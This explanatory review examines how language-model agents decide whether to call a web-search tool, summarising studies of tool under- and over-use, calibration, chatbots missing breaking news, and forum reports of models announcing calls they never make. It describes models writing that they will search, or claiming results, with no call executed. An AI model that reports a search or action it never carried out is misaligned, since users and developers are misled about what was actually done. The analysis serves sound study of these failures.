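# Whether language-model agents search when they are uncertain, and why stated intentions to search go unexecuted

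## How a model decides to search, and how the decision is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing on what it learned in training. Researchers call what it can answer without outside help its parametric knowledge. That knowledge stops at some date, is thin on obscure subjects and contains mistakes, so chatbots now usually come with a search tool. For each question, a model with a search tool either searches or answers from memory, and in most current systems the model's own output determines which.

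It seems sensible for a model to search when it is unsure and otherwise answer directly. It is hard to establish whether models do this, partly because "unsure" can mean several things and partly because a model can write that it is searching without doing so.

### What happens when a model has a search tool

The model itself has no connection to the web. It produces output, and other software, usually called the harness, acts on it. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as code that wraps around the model, builds the prompt, processes the answers and calls external tools. They define an agent as a model plus a harness.

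A developer describes a tool to the model in text, giving its name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the software inserts these definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes the same arrangement for Claude models and identifies a detailed description as by far the biggest factor in how well a tool performs.

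To search, a model generates a marker that opens a tool call, a structured output with the tool's name and inputs that the harness recognises and executes. At each step, the next token may be this marker or an ordinary word. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this choice by dividing the probability of the marker by the sum of that probability and the probability of the most likely other token. In the paper's experiments, the model always emits the most likely token, so it makes a call when the marker is more probable than any other token, which corresponds to a value above one half.

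The harness then reads the request, runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and has the model continue, possibly with another search. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, each response carries a stop reason, and this loop repeats as long as the reason is a tool call waiting for a result. When the model finishes without an outstanding call, control returns to the user. The work between the user's message and that point is called a turn. For web search, Anthropic's own servers run the loop, up to a limit. A response that hits the limit is marked as paused, and the developer's application has to resume it. A harness that treated the pause as the end of the turn would leave the research unfinished even though the model had made no error.

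Text and tool calls are separate items in a response. The sample in Anthropic's *Web search tool* has a text item, "I'll search for when Claude Shannon was born", followed by a second item that contains the query. Only the second makes anything happen. Suppose a user asks when the Harrow Lane swimming baths in Eastmere opened. The baths and the town are invented, and so are these two responses:

| | Output from the model | Kind of output | What the harness does |
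|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | "I will look that up." | Text | Displays it |
| | Search tool, query "Harrow Lane baths Eastmere opened" | Tool call | Runs the search, returns the results, has the model continue |
| | "The baths opened in 1934." | Text, end of turn | Displays it and waits for the user |
| Response B | "I will look that up." | Text, end of turn | Displays it and waits for the user |

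Response B contains an announced search that never takes place, because the harness has nothing to execute and the model does not run again until the user writes something. A model could also write "I looked it up, and the baths opened in 1934" with no call anywhere in the record, which would be a claimed search. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, written for two models from 2025, warns that o3 may promise to call tools in the background or in a later turn, and suggests telling it that if a call is required, it should "emit it now".

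By default, the model decides whether to call a tool, but developers can choose settings that require a call or forbid one. According to Anthropic, several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, don't accept the settings that force a call. Developers who want those models to search more have to ask for it in the prompt.

### History to 2024

Models have not always decided for themselves when to search. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether language models can tell what they know, and concluded that they mostly can. In 2023, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which combined tool use with a model's written reasoning, and Schick and colleagues introduced Toolformer, a model that taught itself to use tools. Other work triggered retrieval when confidence was low, as in the active retrieval of Jiang and colleagues (2023). *From Passive Metric to Active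 Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty, describes a 2024 design by Han and colleagues in which the model drafts an answer, and the system measures the draft's uncertainty and uses a tool only if it exceeds a threshold. In such a design, uncertainty leads to a search by construction. An agent that issues its own calls has no such connection built in, so if its searches track its uncertainty, training must have produced the match.

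### When a search is worth making

What would a good decision look like? *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, treats the tool call as a problem of the value of information, an idea it traces to Howard in 1966: seek evidence only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write this out as a formula. With slightly simpler symbols, let *p*(memory) be the chance of a right answer without the tool, *p*(search) the chance with it, *V* the value of a right answer and *C* the extra cost of the call. Answering from memory is worth *p*(memory) × *V* on average. Searching is worth *p*(search) × *V* − *C*. Searching is the better choice when

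(*p*(search) − *p*(memory)) × *V* > *C*

In the swimming baths example, suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of getting the year right from memory and a 90 percent chance after a search, and that a right answer is worth 50 cents to the user (*V*). Anthropic charges 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. Suppose the text that the results add to the prompt and the user's waiting time cost another four cents. The search then gains 0.30 × 50 = 15 cents and costs 5, so the model should search. It would break even if searching raised the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points. If a wrong answer does active harm, as it might with a drug dose, *V* has to include the harm avoided, and a smaller improvement is enough to justify a search.

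Uncertainty alone is not enough reason to search. A model asked how many people swam in the baths on their opening day may have a 2 percent chance of answering correctly from memory and a 4 percent chance after a search, because nobody put the figure online. The model is about as uncertain as it can be, but it still should not search, because the gain is worth one cent. The survey by Zhang and colleagues repeats the standard distinction between uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more information can reduce, and uncertainty from noise in the data. A search helps only with missing knowledge, and only if the tool can find it.

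If training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise calls, *C* is effectively zero, and under the rule any gain justifies a search. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a gain of 0.01 percentage points. They call the resulting overuse rational, which seems fair because the model is doing what its training rewards.

The model does not have access to the true probabilities and acts, at best, on estimates. Suppose that in the baths example it implicitly estimates an 88 percent chance of getting the year right from memory, when the true chance is 60 percent. Searching then appears to add only two points, worth one cent, so the model answers from memory and gives up ten cents of expected value. Zeng and colleagues stress the opposite error, in which a model underrates its own memory and overrates the tool. Their experiments show both errors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 tool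 calls on problems that it solved unaided more than 90 percent of the time, yet often made no call on problems that it solved less than 20 percent of the time. These were math problems and the tool was a Python interpreter, so the figures do not transfer directly to web search.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model puts 80 percent confidence on a hundred answers and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Good calibration helps with the decision to search, but confidence also has to be lower on the questions the model gets wrong. A model that gives 70 percent for every question and is right on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking which questions to look up. The survey cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which confidence measures with good overall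 calibration often did poorly at separating right from wrong lines of reasoning on a single question.

Product documentation describes the decision differently. Anthropic explains that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, or on anything outside its training data, and answers directly on "stable knowledge" such as established facts. This rule depends largely on the kind of question. It often leads to the same decision as the rule above, since models tend not to know last week's news. It gives no clear guidance for the swimming baths, because the opening year is a stable fact but a model may well have it wrong.

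### Needed or not, called or not

Researchers usually score the decision by crossing two yes-or-no facts: whether the model needed the tool to answer reliably, and whether it called it. Under-use means not calling a tool that was needed. Over-use means calling one that was not. Cheng and colleagues filled in the table for Qwen3-8B with a search tool on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, counting a question as needing the tool if the model failed it at least once in ten tries without one:

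| | Called | Did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | 69 | 146 (under-use) |
| Tool not needed | 108 (over-use) | 494 |

The model called the tool on 177 questions (22 percent of the set) and needed it on 215 (26 percent). Nearly a third of its decisions were wrong, but the two totals are close because unnecessary calls roughly offset missed ones. The call rate (the share of questions with at least one call) therefore can't show on its own whether the model searches when it needs to. The under-use rate also depends on the denominator, at 18 percent of all questions here but 68 percent of those that needed the tool.

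Filling in such a table takes more than one run per question because, as *ToolGate* notes, a single run shows the result either with the call or without it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every question three ways: with no tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to the model. This let them separate need (whether the model falls short on its own) from utility (how much its score changes with the tool). Utility can be negative, when the tool lowers the score, but it can never exceed need, since a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain.

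In their test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 described 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, and a second model checked the facts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32 percent of the entities and scored 0.85, the same as without search. Picking the better outcome for each entity in hindsight would have given 0.94, with searches on 39 percent. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but it chose poorly which entities to search for. The 0.94 somewhat overstates what ideal choices would achieve, because answers vary from run to run and the better of two variable scores is higher on average than either one, even if search contributes nothing.

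### From being uncertain to using the result

An empty cell in the call log can have different causes. A model that doesn't know about the swimming baths must complete several steps to reach a correct answer, and each step can fail independently.

- **Being uncertain.** The model may have the wrong year and give it high probability. Nothing then pushes it towards a search. This is a failure of calibration.
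- **Registering or stating that a search is needed.** A model may be uncertain, in the sense that it gives a different year each time someone asks, without anything in its output or its internal state marking the question as one to look up.
- **Making the call.** Response B in the table of invented responses is a break here: the model states the need and emits no call. Researchers speak of a knowing–doing gap when the action a model takes does not match the one it states or internally represents as right.
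- **Using the result.** The search runs, and the answer ignores the results or gets worse because of them.

Cheng and colleagues formalise the step between the question and the action, in which the model internally registers whether it needs to call a tool. A mismatch between real need and action can therefore arise either between the need and the registration or between the registration and the action. Errors at both points can cancel out. If a model wrongly registers "no need" but calls the tool anyway, the call counts as correct, so a correct call doesn't prove that both steps worked.

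Using a tool often fails to improve a model's answer, and can make it worse. When Wu and colleagues made GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, search for every entity, its score fell on 48 of the 150 entities it had described well unaided, and rose on only 154 of the 350 it had not. The effect was more extreme when Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, used a calculator on a set of hard arithmetic word problems. It scored 0.02 when it called the calculator on 97 percent of the problems, and 0.14 when the experimenters kept only enough of its calls to cover 20 percent. On that task, the model did better with fewer calls, regardless of how uncertain it was.

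### The records that researchers compare

The call log is the most reliable record. It records whether the model sent a structured call and with what query, and Anthropic's responses also include a count of searches. Every claim about whether a model searched should rest on the log rather than on visible text, as response B shows. Visible text still matters because users see it, and because comparing it with the log reveals searches that the model announced or claimed but never ran.

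Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model gives along with its answer. It is easy to collect, but it is also generated text and may not reflect what determines whether the model searches. Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem and computed their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. This captures uncertainty without relying on the model's own report, but it misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

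Researchers also ask models directly whether they need help. In runs that didn't mention tools, Wu and colleagues asked "Do you know the answer?" and whether the model needed help, then compared the replies with tool calls from other runs. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called the tool where it had reported a need, while GPT-5.5 sometimes called it where it had reported none. Llama 3.2 3B called it for every entity, regardless of its replies. Cheng and colleagues point out that judging one's own ability and solving a problem are different tasks, and a model that assesses itself well when asked may not assess itself at all while answering. A mismatch might therefore mean that the model ignored its own judgment, or that it never formed one. Wu and colleagues also infer from each call that the model expected the tool to be useful. This is more a definition than a finding, so their method cannot detect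 a gap between expecting a search to help and making one.

The remaining record is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the model needs a tool to answer the question. Probes can detect information that never appears in the text, so they are the main evidence for the claim that a model "knew" it should search. But finding information in the activations does not establish that the model was using it. Cheng and colleagues trained their necessity probe on whether the model actually needed the tool, so the probe can succeed by detecting anything in the activations that correlates with difficulty, such as the length of an arithmetic expression.

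## Commercial chatbots deciding whether to search the web

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied, adding that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The chatbot from Perplexity, an AI search company, rejected the premise of the question and said that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

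Wired treated the errors as expected behaviour because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that the centre asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and that this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

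The Tow Center argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training data was presumably the same on both dates. If old data alone determined the answer, ChatGPT should have been wrong both times. The centre infers that the answers differed because ChatGPT decided to search on 5 January and apparently had not on 3 January. Old training data still explains what the wrong answer contained, but not why a product with access to the web relied on it.

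That seems the most likely explanation, but two answers are weak evidence. The Tow Center had no call log for the first answer and inferred from the mistake that no search had run. A search could have run on 3 January and returned mostly older pages, even though news organisations had already reported the capture. By 5 January there was far more coverage. OpenAI may also have changed something in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading of Barrett's test and found the problem "apparently already patched". He was guessing about the patch, since growing coverage or chance variation between runs would have looked the same to a user. As CJR points out, AI companies don't disclose how their systems route questions to search, and the routing probably changes often.

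Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. If so, the error may have had nothing to do with the model's uncertainty, because a filter had already limited the computing power available for the question. ChatGPT and Perplexity could therefore have given similar wrong answers for different reasons, and users had no way to tell. The Tow Center regards both as product defects because the companies advertise live search as keeping answers current.

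Several researchers have measured how often commercial models skip a necessary search by asking them many questions that require one and keeping the logs.

### Questions from memory and questions about the present

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) built one set of questions that a model could answer from memory and another that it could not. The paper's current version includes runs from August 2026 and covers OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both companies have newer models.

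The memory set has 783 questions about facts that predate the models' training cutoffs, such as "Who was the president of Mozambique in 1996?" The current set has 288 questions about the present, such as who runs a given company. Kale kept a question in the current set only if its answer had changed after the latest cutoff, so a model that relies on memory will give an outdated answer. For both sets, Kale checked that an ordinary Google search gave the right answer in the first one or two results.

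Each model answered the memory questions twice, once without a search tool and once with it, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. It answered the current questions only with the tool. The prompt asked for an accurate and concise answer and did not mention searching. Models could call the tool at most twice per question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the accepted forms.

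| Share of answers right | Memory set, no search | Memory set, search available | Current set, search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Access to search made a large difference on the memory set. Scores on the current set were lower than one would expect for questions that a simple Google search can answer. Some errors came from poor queries. When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named the wrong person.

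The figures for the two larger models are harder to use because Kale's tables contradict one another. In one table, GPT-5 searched on 418 questions that it had answered incorrectly without search, but its overall accuracy without search implies only about 192 wrong answers in the whole set. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a similar problem. The tables for the smaller models are more consistent, though an early version of the paper assigned two of them to the wrong models, and GPT-5-mini's 84.6 percent is still about three points higher than its table of outcomes allows.

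### How often the models searched

Added together, those tables show that GPT-5-mini searched on 607 of the 783 questions in the memory set (78 percent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 681 (87 percent). GPT-5 searched on 84 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 77 percent, but these two figures should be treated with caution because they come from the contradictory tables. On the current set, GPT-5-mini searched on 252 of 288 questions (87.5 percent) and Haiku on 262 (91 percent).

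Without search, GPT-5-mini got nearly half of the "memory set" wrong and Haiku got more than half wrong, so the set's name is misleading. Many of the searches on it were necessary, even though the models seemed to hardly distinguish between the two sets. Combining the search calls with the answers from the run without search separates the necessary searches from the unnecessary ones. The counts for questions without a search are approximate because they come from subtracting one of Kale's figures from another.

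| Questions in the memory set | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from memory, searched | 363 | 438 |
| Wrong from memory, did not search (under-use) | about 10 | about 21 |
| Right from memory, searched (over-use) | 244 | 243 |
| Right from memory, did not search | about 166 | about 81 |

On these questions, both models almost always searched when they needed to. GPT-5-mini failed to search on about 3 percent of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and Haiku on about 5 percent. Qwen3-8B, the small open model that Cheng and colleagues tested on a different set of questions, failed to search on 68 percent. But the commercial models often searched unnecessarily, GPT-5-mini on about 60 percent of the questions it could already answer and Haiku on 75 percent.

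Much of this over-use was probably worth the money. GPT-5-mini's searches corrected 246 wrong answers and made 26 right ones wrong, a net gain of 220. At the prices assumed in the swimming baths example, 50 cents for a right answer and five cents for a search, that gain is worth $110, and the model's 844 searches cost about $42. There was also no way to tell in advance which of the model's answers were right, so searching whenever there is real doubt will include many questions on which the first guess was correct.

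The results on the current set are more worrying. GPT-5-mini did not search on 36 questions explicitly about the present, Haiku did not search on 26, and they got every one of these wrong. GPT-5-mini searched less often on questions about the present (87.5 percent) than on questions about old facts that it couldn't answer from memory (97 percent). A plausible reason is that it had learned answers to the questions about the present well, but those answers were out of date. A model that never learned who led Mozambique in 1996 might vary in its answers, whereas one that learned who ran a company until last year has one clear answer and little cause for doubt. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture fits the same pattern. To search in such cases, the model has to recognise the question as one whose answer may have changed.

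### Stated confidence

Kale also examined whether a model's confidence predicts which questions are worth looking up. Searching corrected wrong answers more often when the model had been unsure without the tool. When it had been confident, its answers were mostly right already, and searching confirmed them. Searching rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, but did so somewhat more often when the model had been confident.

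Kale then simulated a rule that uses the answer from the run with search only if the model's confidence in the run without search falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more questions to search. The rule was more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen questions to search, and its accuracy peaked at a threshold well below the one that sends every question to search. The rule still fell well short of an ideal rule that searches only when a search leads to the right answer.

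The simulation shows that stated confidence contains useful information about when to search. Kale also concludes that internal confidence must be a major factor in the models' decisions. The simulation can't support that, because Kale's rule, rather than the models, determined when to search. The breakdown by outcome can't either, because it includes only questions the model searched. Comparing the questions the models searched with those they didn't gives better evidence. When answering from memory, GPT-5-mini was right on 40 percent of the questions it chose to search and about 94 percent of the rest. For Haiku, the figures are 36 and about 79 percent. The models therefore have some internal signal that distinguishes questions they can answer from questions they can't, and it affects whether they search. It isn't known whether this signal is the same as the confidence they state when asked.

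Stated confidence at least seems fairly stable. Kale asked for it with two different wordings on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for the two larger models.

Once search was available, the confidence scores became much less reliable. Kale measured this with the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, with larger groups given more weight. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also worsened, from 0.11 to 0.31 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.17 to 0.33 for Haiku.

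Kale attributes this to overconfidence, arguing that having search available raises a model's confidence whether or not the search settled the question. Overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's error of 27 points. The model was right 84.6 percent of the time, so even complete certainty on every answer would produce an error of only 15.4 points. It must also have been underconfident on many answers, unless the published figures contain another mistake. Either way, a model's confidence after a search is a poor basis for deciding whether to search again.

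### Why more searches go with lower accuracy

On the memory set, models were about as accurate with one search as with none, and less accurate with two. On the current set, accuracy was zero without a search, highest after one and lower after two. The drop after a second search was modest for GPT-5-mini, which searched twice on 98 of the 288 questions. It was much steeper for Haiku, but Haiku searched twice on only eight questions, so its figure is very weak evidence.

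A model searches again mainly when the first results have not settled the question, so questions that get a second search are harder than those that get one. The drop on questions with two searches would therefore appear even if models were good at recovering from a failed first query. Kale takes the drop as a sign that they are bad at it, but doesn't quite claim that the second search did harm.

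Suppose a model faces 100 questions. For 80 of them, the first search finds a clear page, and the model stops and gets 90 percent right. For the other 20, the first search finds nothing useful. The model would get four of these right if it answered then, but it searches again and gets ten right. Accuracy is 90 percent on the questions with one search and 50 percent on those with two, even though the second search more than doubled the number of right answers on those 20. Agents also tend to search repeatedly on questions that have no findable answer, which would lower the two-search figure further.

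Search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 40 to 76 percent on the questions it chose to search. Comparing those questions with the ones it didn't search would make the first search look harmful too, because the model could answer about 94 percent of the unsearched questions from memory. Testing the second search in the same way would require stopping a model after its first search and comparing its answers with and without the second search on the same questions.

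Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, compared models' answers with and without web search. They gave four models the opening messages of 1,000 real user conversations and let each model decide whether to search. When a model searched, they reran the message with search turned off. Another language model scored the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5.

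| | Messages searched, of 1,000 | Score with search | Same messages, search off | Score on messages not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Every model scored lower on the messages it searched the web for than on the messages it didn't. For three of the four, this was because those messages were harder, since the models scored even lower on them without search. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers were more complete with search but slightly less factually accurate. It also searched on 83 percent of the messages, and many of those searches probably added little.

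The models differ greatly in how often they search. Given identical messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Unless their knowledge differs far more than their scores suggest, at least one of them searches much too often or much too rarely. Amani and colleagues also used leaked system prompts to give OpenAI models each other's search instructions. When the older o4-mini received GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, its searches fell from 634 to 478. GPT-5.3-chat made 140 under the same instructions, less than a third as many. Most of the difference therefore comes from the models rather than their instructions.

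The unsearched messages scored highest, but that doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that models are good at judging when they do not need to search. The models were never made to search on those messages, so nobody knows how much better the answers would have been. GPT-5.3-chat did not search on 860 messages and averaged 3.97 on them, which leaves plenty of room for errors that a search could have fixed.

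### Time words as a trigger

Kale's questions about the present contain words such as "currently", so a model could search in response to the word without assessing its own knowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) checked this with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are general questions that any large model can answer. The other half concern details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which appeared, as far as the authors know, after the models' training cutoffs. One asks which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question includes the option "Not enough information to answer".

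GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions and on only two of the 200 general ones. But 58 percent of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a recent year or the word "latest", and only one general question did. The two models searched on 98 to 99 percent of the news questions with a cue, while GPT-5 mini searched on 82 percent of those without one and Grok on 77 percent.

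Nearly all the searches that the two models skipped were therefore on questions without a time word. Both models still searched on most of the news questions that lacked a time word and on almost none of the general ones, so they were responding to more than the time words. The skipped searches also led to fewer wrong answers than their number suggests. GPT-5 mini did not search on 17 of the news questions. It got 11 of them right, perhaps partly by eliminating implausible options, chose "not enough information" on four and got two wrong.

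Both this test and Kale's included GPT-5-mini. Across the two, it looked up about 1 percent of the textbook questions, 60 percent of the dated facts that it could recall, and 97 percent of the dated facts that it got wrong. The prompts and question formats differed, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the order is what one would expect if the model searched more when it was less certain. The outdated answers about current office-holders don't fit this pattern.

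By contrast, Mistral Small, another commercial model, searched on only 20 percent of the news questions, although it got 38 of 39 right when it did. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe this as consistent with noticing a gap without acting on it, but allow that the model may simply favor that option. Its instructions, which were to search only when the user asked for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know, probably contributed too. Grok received the same instruction and searched freely, but GPT-5 mini didn't receive it because of an error in the test software, which makes Grok and GPT-5 mini harder to compare. Without a time cue, Mistral searched on just 2 percent of the news questions.

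The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its software recorded a search by Gemini on every question, whether or not Gemini searched, and may have cut off Haiku's answers. The results for both models are therefore unreliable.

### Unfamiliar terms

A newly invented word is a useful test because no model can have learned anything about it and it needs no time cue. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models look up such words as part of a study of advertising aimed at AI agents. The researchers asked a model to rank seven listings for beauty products, food supplements, jobs or holiday rentals. One listing mentioned an invented term. For example, a beauty product might be "free from" Cryo-Active Ceramide Complex. The researchers counted a search only if the query included the term.

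The study included a stronger and a weaker model from each of four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each pair, the stronger model looked up the invented term significantly more often. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Raising it from low to medium generally increased the search rate as well, though the increase was not always statistically significant. Search rates also differed between companies, and both Claude models searched for the term at high rates in all four kinds of listing.

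The measured rates are lower bounds because each model could make only one call, and a model that used it on a real product in the list could not then look up the invented term.

It is less clear why stronger models search more. The terms were equally unfamiliar to all eight models, so differences in knowledge can't explain it. A stronger model may be better at noticing that a term is unfamiliar. It may also read the listings more closely, or take the task more seriously, since the instructions told it to help the user make a safe decision and to take "whatever steps you consider necessary". That wording comes close to inviting a search, and the same models might not look up an unknown word in a casual question.

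## Searches and other tool calls that are announced or claimed but never made

The tests in the previous section compared questions with search calls and mostly ignored what the models wrote about searching. They count a model as not having searched whether it answers from memory without mentioning a search or writes "let me look that up" and then stops. The second failure is stranger because the model stated the right decision but didn't act on it. It can also do more harm, because the user either waits for a result that never comes or trusts one that the model made up.

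### GPT-4.1 and "One moment please!"

In 2025, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reported on the company's forum that the model sometimes announced tool calls it never made. The developer who started the thread *GPT-4.1 sometimes says “One moment…” / “Hang tight…” but never calls a tool* had an application that gave the model about ten tools. The calls usually worked, but occasionally the model wrote something like "One moment please!" and stopped. In the example the developer posted, the model wrote that it would look for a way to restore the user's M drive. The response contained no tool call, and its finish reason was "stop", the value for output that has ended normally.

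The fault appeared in both of OpenAI's APIs and in the Playground, its web page for trying out models, so the developer's code can't have been the only cause. It was intermittent, and some inputs triggered it more than others. Two other developers replied that they had the same problem. A third suggested stating in the first tool's description that the model must send a call in the same response that announces it, and said this would help "a bit".

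OpenAI seems to have known about the behaviour. Its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* includes a sample prompt for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software. The prompt instructs the model to "ACTUALLY make the tool call" when it says it is going to make one, instead of ending its turn. OpenAI's guide for o3 has a similar warning.

OpenAI also recommends three reminders for every agent prompt:

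- **Persistence.** Keep going until the user's query is completely resolved before ending the turn.
- **Tool-calling.** If unsure about the content of files or the structure of the code, use the tools to read them, and do not guess.
- **Planning (optional).** Plan before each call and reflect on the results of earlier ones.

The first addresses tool calls that are announced but never made, since its stated purpose is to stop the model from handing control back too early. The second asks the model to call a tool whenever it is uncertain.

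OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%", but doesn't say whether that means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. It gives a separate figure only for the planning reminder, a 4 percent increase in the pass rate. The other two may account for most of the gain, but the effects of separate instructions don't necessarily add up. The score also measures repaired software, so it could rise because the model read more files or tested its changes more thoroughly, even if the model had always made the tool calls it announced. The model had no internet access, so the test didn't involve web search.

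### How often this happens

No one seems to have published how often any 2026 model announces a search and then doesn't make it. Forum threads show that this happens, but not how often, because developers post when something breaks and don't count the times it works.

The closest figures are for reminders and other follow-up tasks. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In one setup, the model had a scheduling tool and could keep a promise to remind the user only by calling that tool before its turn ended. The study tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

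With the scheduler available, the small models failed to make the call for 16.4 percent of the promises that needed one. More than half of these failures were in replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. Excluding those replies, the rate was 7.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 11.8), ranging from zero for Gemma 4 12B to 9.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.2 percent, with an interval from zero to 4. That rate is less certain than the interval suggests, because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the replies, including its own.

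These are percentages of announced calls, so the percentage of all answers that announce a call and never make it would be much smaller. If a model announced a call in one answer out of ten and failed to make 1.2 percent of those calls, this would happen in about one answer in 800.

The figures may not apply to search. A model needs the search result to answer the question, but it can finish a reply about tomorrow's rent without setting a reminder, so models could skip promised searches less often than promised reminders. These models' rates in normal use may also differ, because the study ran the small models with reasoning off and GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest reasoning effort.

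Other studies count missing calls without recording whether the model announced them. *ToolTurns* (2026) ran nine agents through 2,620 dialogues each. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3 percent of the users' first requests without calling any of the tools that fetch data or carry out actions, and succeeded on 44.3 percent of those. The other eight agents made no such call on between 1.1 and 9.2 percent of first requests. In some of its failures, GPT-5.4-mini may have announced a call and not made it, but the published counts don't separate these cases from answers given from memory.

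### Why the call is missing

The invented response about the swimming baths, "I will look that up" with nothing after it, could have several causes. The user would see the same thing each time. The records behind the response would differ:

| Cause | What the model produced | What the harness recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The model ended its turn after the promise | Text only, with a normal stop | No call |
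| The call was malformed | Text and a faulty call, for example with a wrong input name | An error, or no call if the harness took it for text |
| The harness dropped the call | Text and a valid call | No call |
| The tool failed | Text and a valid call | A call and an error |

The harness's log reliably shows whether a search ran, because the agent does not write it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). When a search didn't run, the log doesn't always show the reason, because the first and third causes both leave it without an entry for the search. Telling those two causes apart requires reading the model's raw output, before the harness processes it.

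The GPT-4.1 reports fit the first cause, as far as an outsider can tell. But OpenAI's servers turn the model's raw output into text and tool calls before developers receive it, so a call that the servers failed to recognise might have looked the same to developers, and only OpenAI could check whether that happened.

In *Agents yield plans instead of answers*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, a developer describes agents that reply "I will now…" and then do nothing. This generally happened when the agent assumed it had a tool that did not exist or when a tool had failed, but sometimes neither was true. One reply recommends running the model in a loop until it calls a special tool that means "finished". If the model only announced an action, the harness would then run it again instead of stopping.

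That fix depends on the model making another call. The agents in *ToolTurns* had a finishing tool of this kind, but in 56.1 percent of its dialogues the open model GPT-OSS wrote its answer as plain text instead of using the tool. The software treated the text as a message to the user, so tasks often stayed open after the model had answered.

#### Training that rewards reassuring text

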